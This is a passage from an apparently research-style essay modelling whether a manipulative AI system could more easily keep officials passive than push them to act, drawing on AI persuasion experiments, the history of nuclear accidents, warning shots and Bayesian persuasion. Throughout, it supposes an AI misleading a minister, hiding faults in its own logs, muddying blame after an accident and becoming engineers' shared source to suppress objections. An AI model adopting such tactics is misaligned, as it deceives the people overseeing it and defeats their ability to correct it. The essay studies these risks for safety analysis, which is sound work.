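|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to sign a petition | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Invest a small bonus | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
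| Give up bonus money to try the supplement | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Only the results for petitions and investments differed significantly from those for the cards. The odds ratios, which compare the odds of acting in two groups, were 1.34 for petitions and 1.52 for investments with the manipulating AI. With the other AI, they were 1.25 and 1.38.

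The gain of five to seven points on petitions is much smaller than the 12.8 and 19.7 points in the UK experiments. One likely reason is that the people who read the cards also received one-sided arguments, so the gain measures what an AI adds to ordinary advocacy. Among other differences, the campaign groups here were invented, and participants only had to say they were willing to sign anonymously.

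Telling the AI to manipulate people made it use manipulative tactics far more often, but made no significant difference to what people did. In the policy conversations, another AI model judged that 30.3% of the AI's replies contained such tactics, against 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. This could mean that such appeals backfire, or that the AI used them more on people who were already resisting. Either way, the study gives little reason to think that an AI needs emotional pressure to get people to act.

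It also supports the idea that people's attitudes can change without a matching change in their actions. The AI instructed to manipulate was better than the cards at getting people to switch their preferred supplement, but hardly any better at getting them to give up money for it.

### Outside a paid survey

All these participants were paid to take part, and most would probably not otherwise have spent seven or fourteen minutes discussing a petition or a policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

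The acts also required little of people, who gave an email address or part of a small bonus and did not risk their jobs. An official who signs away control of a power grid might face an inquiry, and might also feel the omission bias described earlier, since the signature could cause harm that would not otherwise happen. Most people have no such worry about signing a petition against child poverty. The experiments show that an AI can bring about easy acts that people mostly approve of, but not how quickly its influence declines as the act involves more sacrifice or risk.

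An AI also has to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 through a chatbot and $100 through traditional campaigning. Most of the chatbot cost came from getting people to talk to it. The researchers invited people to chat through advertisements on Meta's social media platforms and paid $3.68 per conversation, including about five cents for the AI. In one of their survey experiments, support for a policy was still about 5 points higher roughly a month after a conversation. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change, each change costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

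The $100 figure for traditional campaigning is much less certain. It assumes that showing someone a video advertisement costs five cents, and that the advertisement has only 1% of the effect in real life that it had in the survey. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost to about $7. The chatbot estimate, by contrast, assumes that conversations work just as well outside the survey as inside it. Under assumptions less favourable to the chatbot, traditional campaigning would be far cheaper.

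These figures are for opinions about policy. Applying the same method to the second petition experiment gives roughly $12 to $19 per extra signature, if a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68 and is as effective as in the survey. This estimate is very optimistic, but it suggests that getting someone to take a small action need not cost more than changing their opinion lastingly, because the persuasion only has to last until the person signs.

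Another obstacle is getting many people to talk to the chatbot at all. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The models in this study are now old, and later ones are probably more persuasive, but that does not by itself make strangers start a conversation. An AI that already advises a minister does not face this obstacle, because the minister is already talking to it.

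### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested an AI that tried to talk people out of acting. In the petition experiments the AI always urged people to sign, and in the charity experiment it always urged them to give. Akbulut and colleagues had their AI argue against a policy in some conversations, but participants who came to oppose the policy then received a petition against it, so the researchers were still measuring action. The nearest case may be the study by Chen and colleagues, in which an AI argued for the status quo by defending the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, but the researchers recorded only opinions.

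No study seems to have directly compared an AI's ability to get people to act with its ability to stop them from acting. Evidence that AI can move people to act doesn't contradict the view that inaction is easier to produce, because an AI could be good at both and still be better at preventing action.

To settle this, researchers could randomly assign people to one of three conversations with the same AI about a single act, such as signing a petition against police use of facial recognition. The AI would urge signing in the first conversation, discourage it in the second, and discuss the petition neutrally in the third. The neutral conversation would control for the effect of simply spending time on the subject.

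The choice of petition would matter. If only 10% of people signed after the neutral conversation, the discouraging AI could lower the rate by 10 points at most, while the urging AI could raise it by up to 90. A petition that about half would sign would be fairer. Suppose that 50% signed after the neutral conversation, 65% after being urged and 30% after being discouraged. Out of every 100 people, the AI would have persuaded 15 of the 50 who would not otherwise have signed and stopped 20 of the 50 who would have, so inaction would have been the easier target. The experiment would need to be large, because even with 10,000 participants, chance alone could make two equal effects appear to differ by about four points.

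The experiment should also record how strongly people supported the petition beforehand, to show whether the AI was discouraging committed supporters or only people who barely cared. It should also vary what happens if people do nothing. For half of the participants, a small donation to the campaign could go ahead unless they cancelled it, so the discouraging AI would have to persuade them to act. If it did much worse with this half, much of its success with the others would be due to the ease of doing nothing.

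The last part would be a follow-up after a real event, such as news that the police had arrested the wrong person because of a facial recognition error. Without it, the researchers would learn only whether an AI can keep people from acting on an ordinary day. Since nobody can schedule such an event, they could cover several causes, decide in advance which events would count, and contact a different random group of participants each month with a new chance to act. When an event occurred, they would compare the last group contacted before it with the first group contacted after it. The follow-up also raises an ethical difficulty. Researchers normally explain at the end of a session what the AI was trying to do, but that explanation could undo the effect they want to follow, so they would need permission to delay it.

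## The view that alarm returns after a visible accident

On this view, calm that rests on a false belief lasts only until something visible contradicts that belief. Suppose the AI system has kept the minister calm since October. In February, a similar handover abroad goes wrong and blacks out a city for two days. The minister remembers the memo and suspends the work that afternoon, so four months of successful manipulation have gained the system very little.

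### Why induced calm could be brittle

Reassuring people about a danger doesn't reduce it. If the grid system is unsafe, it will keep producing faults while everyone ignores it, and any of them might become public. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a fault that the whole country notices. The chance of at least one is about 10% over two months, 46% over a year and 95% over five years. Passivity may also make the accident worse, because nobody fixes anything in the meantime. When the accident happens, people learn that the danger is real and that someone misled them about it.

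Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. Birkland's *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that they could lead interest groups to mobilise. It also found that groups often try to expand or contain the issue afterwards. The supplier of the grid system would presumably try to contain it by issuing a statement that called the blackout a local fault, and the system itself might well draft that statement.

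An accident can also give people a grievance they did not have before. In the 1970s, many sociologists thought that every society had enough discontent for a protest movement, and that whether one appeared depended on organisation and money. Edward Walsh questioned this in a 1981 study of the communities around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Local protest against nuclear power rose sharply after the accident, and Walsh argued that such *suddenly imposed grievances* deserved more attention.

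He did not think the accident was the only cause. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of protest over radioactive waste, quotes his remark that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available". But Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four protest groups near the plant and found that in two of the communities, recruitment was less likely to follow established social networks. An AI that watched only known activists and their friends could therefore miss many of the people who would join protests after an accident.

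*Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran's paper on the East European revolutions of 1989, explains why the change could be very quick. Kuran argues that people often hide their opposition because speaking up alone is risky. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. A public can therefore look content when most people privately want change.

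Suppose ten engineers all have private doubts about the handover. The first, who wrote the memo, will object regardless. The second and third will each object once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never object. At first only the memo's author speaks, because no one else will object until at least two others have. Then the blackout abroad slightly frightens the second engineer, who now needs only one other person to have objected. The second engineer objects, then the third, and so on through the ninth. Eight engineers have changed what they say in public, although the blackout slightly changed the mind of only one.

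If the blackout had instead frightened the fifth engineer, who would then have needed three others to speak up rather than four, nothing would have happened. This makes it very hard for anyone, including the manipulator, to predict when a quiet public will speak up. The model also works only if people already have doubts. It fits Chloe, the official who thinks the system is dangerous but that it is too late to act, because seeing others act may convince her that there is still time. Anna sincerely believes the system is safe, so she has no hidden doubts to reveal. If an AI reassured everyone as thoroughly as Anna has been reassured, this mechanism would be much less likely to bring alarm back.

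### Nuclear weapons after the test ban

Over the decades, alarm about nuclear technology has faded and returned. In the 1950s, weapons tests spread radioactive ash across the Pacific, radioactive rain fell on Chicago, and strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that in 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British tests everywhere except underground. By 1965 the figure had fallen to 16%, and the issue soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded.

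The United States conducted more weapons tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and both superpowers kept building and improving their missiles.

Boyer gives five reasons why people stopped worrying. The treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with Moscow really had improved. Once the tests moved underground, people could no longer see the danger or find it in their milk. The government promoted civilian nuclear power, which gave the atom a more hopeful image. Nuclear strategy became a subject for a small circle of experts, who argued in their theory of deterrence that the weapons' purpose was to prevent their use. Finally, the Vietnam War dominated the news and the peace movement. In a 1969 poll that asked people for the country's two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. SANE, the largest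 group against nuclear testing, dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name that year.

These reasons closely resemble reassurance, confusion and distraction, but they were mostly unplanned. Boyer considers whether the Pentagon and its contractors talked the public into apathy, and finds this explanation insufficient because they had been trying to influence the public since the early 1950s, which can't explain why concern collapsed when it did. The episode is therefore better evidence of how calm ends in general than of how deliberately induced calm would end.

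Alarm about nuclear weapons returned around 1980, although none had gone off by accident. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to radioactive contamination from power plants, the return of the Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups for other causes. American groups began to unite behind a "nuclear freeze", under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The end of the Vietnam War and the return of the Cold War seem to have mattered at least as much as any single event.

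The calm had also lasted about fifteen years, a long time for something supposedly brittle. That would have been long enough for a manipulator who needed a quiet public until March, or even for a decade. The test ban is a worrying precedent because it removed the most visible symptom of the danger and left most of the danger in place. The grid system could do something similar by learning to stop producing odd log entries.

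### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactor accidents test this view more precisely because each has a date. CBS News has periodically asked Americans whether they approve of building more nuclear power plants. Approval fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it was 34% after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986. It had risen to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% in the days after the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011.

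Approval was therefore lower after each accident, by 12 to 23 percentage points, though the polls were years apart and other things will have contributed. The recoveries varied widely. Approval took two decades to get from 34% back to 57%. But Gallup, which asks a different question, found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both just before Fukushima and a year later. In Japan, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* did not find a majority for restarting the reactors until 2023.

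Three Mile Island had fairly modest effects on policy. American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before the accident, mainly because of costs and weak demand, so the accident doesn't fully explain the long pause in construction. The station's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985, despite years of local protest.

Chernobyl is a better test, because the same radioactive cloud drifted over several countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), counted protests reported in national newspapers and found that reactions differed greatly. Germany had a surge of demonstrations, blockades and sabotage. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no more protesters, and the Netherlands had no detectable change. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, officials forbade children to play on the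 grass, and lettuces were left unharvested. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, the French authorities declared similar lettuces harmless.

France and the Netherlands received less radiation on average than Germany, but the authors argue that nobody could have known this in the first weeks, when a change in the wind could turn any region into a hot spot. They think the difference was political. German activists were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the explosion. The main opposition party was against the plant too. In France, the movement had withered after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept the reactor programme they had promised to change. Every major French party supported nuclear power.

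Opinion polls show a similar spread. In the table, the "anti-nuclear lead" is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. The last column shows how much of each government's 1974 plan for nuclear power's share of electricity had been achieved by 1988.

| Country | Anti-nuclear lead, 1978 | Anti-nuclear lead, 1987 | Share of 1974 plan achieved by 1988 |
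|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |

In Belgium and France, where the reactors were built anyway, people became less opposed to them, even though Chernobyl happened during that period. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people adjust their views to what they can change, and that those who see no way to stop the reactors gradually stop thinking of them as a problem. If this is right, making the handover look unstoppable could produce fatalists, some of whom might become complacent after a few years. Fewer people would then be ready to object after an accident.

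The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It covers eight countries at two dates nine years apart, and according to the paper itself, Britain's programme shrank for reasons that had little to do with protest. The order of events in Italy also fits the paper's argument poorly. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and the remaining plants then closed, so Chernobyl could have changed opinion first and policy second.

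Germany's nuclear phase-out is a clear case of an accident changing policy. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. That summer, parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a little late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then the alarm had faded, and about six in ten Germans told pollsters for the broadcaster ARD that the closure was wrong, but the law was still in force.

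Britain received the same news from Japan and kept its plans for new reactors.

### Reasons to expect less from an accident

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the *issue-attention cycle*. For some time, only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines as they become discouraged, bored or frightened by the thought, and eventually another issue takes its place. If public alarm after the blackout followed this cycle, the grid system would not need to prevent the outcry. It could agree to a suspension, wait until people missed the savings that the handover had promised, and then propose starting again.

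But Downs also noted that the laws and agencies created during the enthusiastic stage often outlast it, as Germany's phase-out did. So it matters a lot whether people use the alarm to make lasting changes. A suspension that expires in six months would suit the system far better than a law forbidding the handover.

Among people who worry about AI, a *warning shot* is a harm small enough to survive but alarming enough to change behaviour. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* gives a personal example. Its author knew a habit was unhealthy but did nothing about it until a blood test at work came back with bad results. The author had learned nothing new about the risk, but the numbers made it feel real, and the author changed the habit almost immediately.

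Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that warning shots would probably change little. He pointed out that even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Others have drawn the same lesson. In a remark quoted in the discussion of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Yudkowsky complains about people who no longer want to take vaccines.

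The pandemic is imperfect evidence that disasters fail to move people, because governments closed schools and borders within weeks and paid for vaccines that arrived in under a year. But they mostly failed to make the next pandemic less likely. The grid story could go the same way if the minister switches off the version of the system that failed and then lets the handover continue with its successor.

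People may also disagree about whether a warning shot has happened. The essayist Gwern says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that alarmed some users in 2023 by threatening them. Some people saw this as a sign of worse to come, while others saw it as a minor bug that the company could easily patch. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people who dismiss it can always point that out. This gives a persuasive AI plenty of room to offer its own interpretation.

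An alarmed public can also want the wrong thing. A frightening display of AI's abilities might convince a government that AI is extremely powerful and that the country should build more of it before a rival does. In the grid story, the minister might react to the blackout abroad by deciding that the country needs a more capable system as soon as possible.

Finally, officials can hide an accident. Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told the public nothing for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. French authorities claimed that the cloud had stopped at the border, and Koopmans and Duyvendak note that hardly anyone in France challenged this claim. They also mention several serious accidents in the 1950s and 1960s that received little attention at the time, including one that contaminated a huge area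 in the Urals. We know about Chernobyl partly because radiation crosses borders and foreigners had instruments to measure it. An AI system's misbehaviour might leave evidence only in logs that the system maintains.

This evidence also has a selection problem, because researchers study accidents that caused an outcry more often than those that didn't. *Movement Emergence and Success* avoids this by starting with 20 communities that faced risky building projects, whether or not anyone had protested. Only one produced a movement, which was short-lived and very tame. A proposed project is less frightening than a meltdown, so the result doesn't show how often accidents revive alarm, but it suggests that people don't organize against most dangers.

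### Would investors notice?

The economist Tyler Cowen uses a similar idea to argue against people who expect an AI catastrophe. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asks why they don't bet on falling markets. The usual answer is that nobody could collect if the world ended. Cowen replies that signs of danger would appear first, so an investor could profit from them and give the money away while it could still do some good.

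Some people Cowen debated said there would be no signs, because a sufficiently capable AI would deceive everyone until it was too late. Cowen thinks this is a weak position, because it implies that nothing that happens over, say, the next twenty years will persuade even a few more investors. He asks why anyone should believe it now if twenty years of evidence and argument would not persuade anyone else.

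The people he debated do have an answer to the last question. You do not need to have seen suspicious accounts to believe that a skilled embezzler would leave clean ones. Your belief rests on what embezzlers want and can do, and you would not expect next year's accounts to make it more persuasive. Prices are also a poor test if investors are among the people being deceived or get their analysis from the same AI systems.

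But this reply is a problem for anyone who hopes that an accident will alarm people. If the AI is good enough to leave no signs, there will be no accident, and calm will last until the end. If it is not that good, Cowen is right that some of the evidence should reach investors. It seems more plausible than either extreme that early, clumsy systems will leave signs and later ones will not. The AI incidents of 2026 were public, for example. In that case, accidents can revive alarm only for a limited period, and a long calm is more reassuring when systems are clumsy than when they are capable.

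Even then, the market could stay high while investors saw the danger. They might expect to sell in time, or expect the companies to make a lot of money before anything went wrong. Cowen's argument is therefore better as a challenge to people who expect no signs at all than as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

### When events did revive alarm

Visible harm seems to matter more than the size of the danger. According to Birkland, public anger over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill legislation. Three Mile Island had intangible effects and led to less concrete results, though he also points out that nuclear politics were already polarised. The response to an accident can also make the danger visible. After Chernobyl, Germans saw their local councils close playgrounds because of radiation that nobody could see. The German federal government wanted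 to play down the risk but had no power to make the states and towns agree.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that an event must come early enough for people to respond and should be sudden and unexpected. If power cuts grew one minute longer each month, people might simply buy candles.

People also need a clear culprit. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) summarises research suggesting that activists must define a harm and convincingly assign blame for it before people will mobilise. Blame was easy to assign when a single company's tanker hit a reef, but much harder with COVID-19, where people still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. If a city loses power during a storm while an AI system, a foreign supplier and a tired engineer are all involved in running the grid, the AI only has to keep all three explanations plausible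 to stop people from agreeing on whom to blame.

The German case shows the value of organised groups that are ready to act when an accident happens. Activists at Wackersdorf had people, a target and a plan before the explosion gave them a much larger audience. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* makes the same point about individuals. Its author describes having worked out in advance what it would mean if a computer could talk, and so drew the conclusions at once when ChatGPT appeared. The author thinks several earlier warning shots failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that public but survivable displays of AI misbehaviour now look more likely than people once assumed, and that almost nobody is working on what to do when one happens. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping campaign groups small before an accident,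 which is much easier than calming a crowd after a blackout.

The last condition is *a remedy at hand*. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes policy as depending on three streams: recognition of a problem, a worked-out proposal, and a favourable political mood. An accident can supply the first and perhaps the third, but somebody must already have written the proposal. Germany had one to return to after Fukushima in 2011, because an earlier government had passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and Merkel's coalition had loosened it only a few months before the accident.

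But a very small remedy may be enough to end the alarm. When Chernobyl exploded, the Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new reactors, with an election approaching. It quickly postponed the decision and ordered new safety studies, and only a few dozen people came to the protests that followed. The two existing Dutch reactors kept running. The grid system could likewise recommend a short pause and a safety review while continuing to run the regions it already controls. And if the ministry has by then dismissed the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand, even an alarmed minister may have no safe way to take back control.

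## A worked model of when inaction is cheaper to induce

A small calculation can show when a manipulator would do better to keep people passive and when to get them to act. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and the aim is to see which ones matter. The calculation begins with one person, then adds colleagues, and then time.

### One person who cannot be fooled

Economists have a standard model of how far one person can steer another's choice by controlling what the other learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but has to report the results honestly. A perfectly thorough investigation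 would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in every seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time. These convictions meet the judge's standard, because half of the incriminated defendants are guilty.

The judge is rational, knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation, and allows for it correctly. This limits the prosecutor in only one way. A message can raise or lower the judge's belief in guilt, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the judge's initial belief. If the average were higher, the judge could expect to become more suspicious and so should be more suspicious already.

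Now put the minister in the judge's place. Let *m* be the minister's initial belief that the handover is dangerous, and let *t* be the minister's action threshold, the probability of danger at which suspending the handover is worth its cost. If a suspension costs £20 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, *t* is 0.2. If it costs £80 million, *t* is 0.8. The model assumes that:

- the danger is either real or not, and the minister either acts or does not;
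- the manipulator knows *m* and *t*;
- the minister knows the rule by which the manipulator chooses its messages, and the manipulator cannot break that rule;
- the manipulator cannot bribe or threaten the minister;
- a minister whose belief is exactly at the threshold does what the manipulator wants.

Suppose a manipulator wants the minister to act, and its messages succeed with probability *q*. The minister's belief is at least *t* after a successful message and at least 0 after any other, so the average belief is at least *q* × *t*. Since the average has to equal *m*, *q* can be at most *m*/*t*. The manipulator can reach this limit by always raising the alarm when the danger is real, and raising it often enough when there is no danger that the minister's belief after an alarm is exactly *t*. If *m* is at least *t*, the minister will act without persuasion. The highest probability of action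 the manipulator can achieve is therefore **min(1, *m*/*t*)**.

For inaction, the same argument applies to the belief that the handover is safe. That belief starts at 1 − *m*, and the minister stays passive if it is at least 1 − *t*. A manipulator can therefore induce inaction with probability at most **min(1, (1 − *m*)/(1 − *t*))**.

With *m* = 0.3, the two formulas give:

| Cost of acting | Highest chance of inaction | Highest chance of action |
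|---|---|---|
| High (*t* = 0.8) | 100% | 37.5% |
| Low (*t* = 0.2) | 87.5% | 100% |

Inaction is easier to induce than action when acting is demanding, and the reverse is true when acting is easy. A lower *m* would also favour inaction. The reluctance to act that psychologists have found would probably do the same by effectively raising *t*.

But the two figures of 100% describe what the minister would do if the manipulator kept quiet. As before, the fair comparison is between people whom the manipulator has to win over. Take an engineer who is 90% sure that the handover is dangerous and would object at 50%. The system can keep this engineer quiet at most 20% of the time. Now take an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the country needs the AI in control to avoid blackouts this winter, and who would sign the order at 50%. The system can get this signature at most 20% of the time.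 The formulas are symmetrical, so they don't favour inaction in themselves. Inaction is easier to induce because, for most dangers, most people start out below the threshold at which they would act.

The best way to calm a worried minister also stops working if the system gives too many false reassurances. Suppose there are 1,000 ministers with *m* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.2, all of whom would suspend the handover if they heard nothing. The handover is safe in 700 cases and dangerous in 300. The system reassures the minister in all the safe cases and in 175 of the dangerous ones, and admits the danger in the other 125. Each reassured minister knows that 175 of the 875 reassurances are false. That is exactly the 20% risk they will tolerate, so all 875 let the handover continue. If the system reassured everyone, its reassurance would carry no information and all 1,000 would suspend the handover.

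The slightest further bad news would therefore make any of the 875 act. The system could leave some margin by bringing their belief down to 10%, but it would then have to admit the danger more often and could keep only about 78% of the ministers passive. It also has to know where the threshold is. If it aims for 20% and the true threshold is 15%, it keeps nobody passive. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that a real prosecutor might not know how sure a judge needs to be, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who does not know what the judge initially believed.

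These ministers know how often the system misleads them, so it is debatable whether it has deceived them. On average, they don't lose by listening to it. A minister who always suspends pays £20 million. Under the system's scheme, the expected loss is also £20 million, with £2.5 million from suspensions and £17.5 million from undetected dangers. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove something similar for a misaligned AI that advises a person on many yes-or-no questions and wants as many "yes" answers as possible. When the questions are independent, the person does no better than by ignoring the AI. When they are related, the person can benefit, but by at most half of what they would have scored alone.

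The system does worse if it can say whatever it likes instead of committing to a rule in advance. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that a judge who hears only the prosecutor's unsupported word will ignore it and always acquit. A minister who knew what the system wanted would likewise do what they already planned to do. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) regards the assumption of commitment as a poor fit for open-ended conversation. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a reputation can partly replace a formal commitment, and a minister who had seen a few hundred of the system's past warnings would have some idea of its habits. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating with a rational listener gains the sender more than commitment can, so the figures in the table are upper limits.

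### Ten colleagues, or a hundred

Kamenica and Gentzkow's results extend fairly easily to several listeners if the sender gains separately from each person it persuades, or if it can only make public statements. Neither condition fits a system that talks to officials privately and needs a certain number of them on its side. For simplicity, we can ignore how the messages work and ask how the group's decision changes when a manipulator changes each member's chance of acting. We assume that all members have the same chance and decide independently.

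Suppose that at least eight of ten regional directors must agree to stop the handover. If each director has a 90% chance of voting to stop it, the group will stop it about 93% of the time. If the system lowers each director's chance to 70%, the group's chance falls to about 38%. A fairly modest effect on each person more than halves the group's chance of acting.

The result is very different if any one of ten safety engineers can halt the handover alone. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Halving each engineer's chance to 15% reduces this only to about 80%.

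The two cases have different starting probabilities, so they are easier to compare if the system has the same aim in both. To get the chance of a halt below 10%, it would have to lower each director's chance of acting from 90% to about 55%, but each engineer's from 30% to about 1%. The engineers are much harder to neutralise, even though each is far less inclined to act than a director.

A small change in the rules can undo this protection. If the law required two engineers to object instead of one, halving each engineer's chance of objecting would cut the probability of a halt from about 85% to 46%. But requiring a second objector also reduces false alarms. If each engineer has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake when the handover is safe, the probability of a false alarm is 40% when one objection is enough to stop it and about 9% when two are required.

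The AI could also look for someone to do harm. Suppose that a hundred technicians each hold a password that would give the AI control of the grid. If each has a 1% chance of handing it over, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Raising each technician's chance to 5% lifts that to about 99%, even though most would still refuse. In the petition experiments, AI had an effect much larger than four percentage points, though the act was far less serious.

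All three arrangements could exist in the same ministry. Inaction is easier to induce under the directors' arrangement, action is easier under the technicians', and inaction is hard to secure under the engineers'. Whoever writes the rules for the grid can therefore change which kind of manipulation works, even if nobody becomes wiser or more suspicious.

### Staying passive until March

Inaction has to last, whereas a single act may be enough. Assume, as in the earlier blackout example, that each month brings an independent 5% chance of an event that rouses people. Assume also that any such event ends the calm for good, which is harsher on the manipulator than the history of accidents justifies. The calm then lasts six months with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and 24 months with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

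A manipulator that needs a single act benefits from having more time. If it has a 5% chance each month of getting a signature, its chance of succeeding is about 26% within six months and about 71% within 24 months. This assumes that failure has no consequences for it. In practice, an official who refused might report the attempt, and the manipulator might not get another.

We can combine these figures with those for one person. Suppose the system can either keep a minister with a low threshold passive, which works 87.5% of the time at first, or make one attempt to get a costly signature, which works 37.5% of the time. If the handover takes six months, keeping the minister passive works about 64% of the time and is the better choice. If it takes 24 months, that falls to about 26%. Trying for the signature becomes the better choice once the handover takes 17 months or more.

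A manipulator that wants a signature can also choose when to persuade. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) studies someone who must get an offer accepted before a deadline but cannot control what the other person hears elsewhere. It finds that this persuader has an incentive to keep uncertainty high early on and persuade close to the deadline, when outside news has little time to undo the effect. A manipulator that needs someone to do nothing for months cannot avoid outside news in this way.

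Delay may be easier to obtain than these sums suggest. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a biased adviser who controls the tests that inform an irreversible decision, such as a regulator's decision about when to recall a drug. An adviser who wants delay can give the regulator a reason to wait by promising test results later. The regulator will believe this promise only if their interests are fairly close. Otherwise, the adviser can still gain by releasing a little information whenever the regulator is about to act.

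An adviser who wants quick action is in a worse position than one who wants delay. The regulator waits if it expects more information soon, so the adviser has to reveal everything at once and may end up worse off than if it had no information. An AI system could therefore plausibly keep the minister waiting by promising a full audit in February, but that promise would not hurry an official into signing. The result assumes that the adviser can't hide a test it has run, which may not hold for an AI that keeps its own logs.

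### What the model leaves out

The group calculation assumed that people decide independently. But ten engineers may all read the same newspaper or ask the same AI system about the log entries. In the extreme case, either all of them act or none do, and the group behaves like one person.

| Rule | Change in each person's chance of acting | Group's chance if they decide independently | Group's chance if they all move together |
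|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten must agree to halt | 90% to 70% | 93% to 38% | 90% to 70% |
| Any one of ten can halt | 30% to 15% | 97% to 80% | 30% to 15% |
| Any one of a hundred can do harm | 1% to 5% | 63% to 99% | 1% to 5% |

None of the three results holds in the last column. Ten engineers who can each halt the handover no longer offer much protection, because if one is reassured, so are the others. The hundred technicians are no longer an easy target either. Real groups fall somewhere between the last two columns. A system trying to keep the engineers from acting would therefore gain a lot by becoming the source they all consult.

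A shared shock can also work against the system, despite the voting rule that made inaction easy to secure. Suppose the system has talked each of the ten directors down to a 70% chance of voting to stop the handover, which gives the group a 38% chance of stopping it. If one director privately hears bad news and becomes 95% likely to vote to stop it, the group's chance rises only to about 45%. But if a blackout abroad makes all ten directors 95% likely to vote that way, the group's chance rises to about 99%.

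The second omission is that real listeners are not perfectly rational, and some respond too little to evidence. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers a judge whose belief moves only halfway to where the evidence should take it. If the minister updated this way, a single message could still keep the low-threshold minister passive about 78% of the time. It could never induce the costly act, because even proof of danger would raise the minister's belief only from 30% to 65%. The paper shows that a series of messages can do better than one, so an adviser who sends several might overcome this limit.

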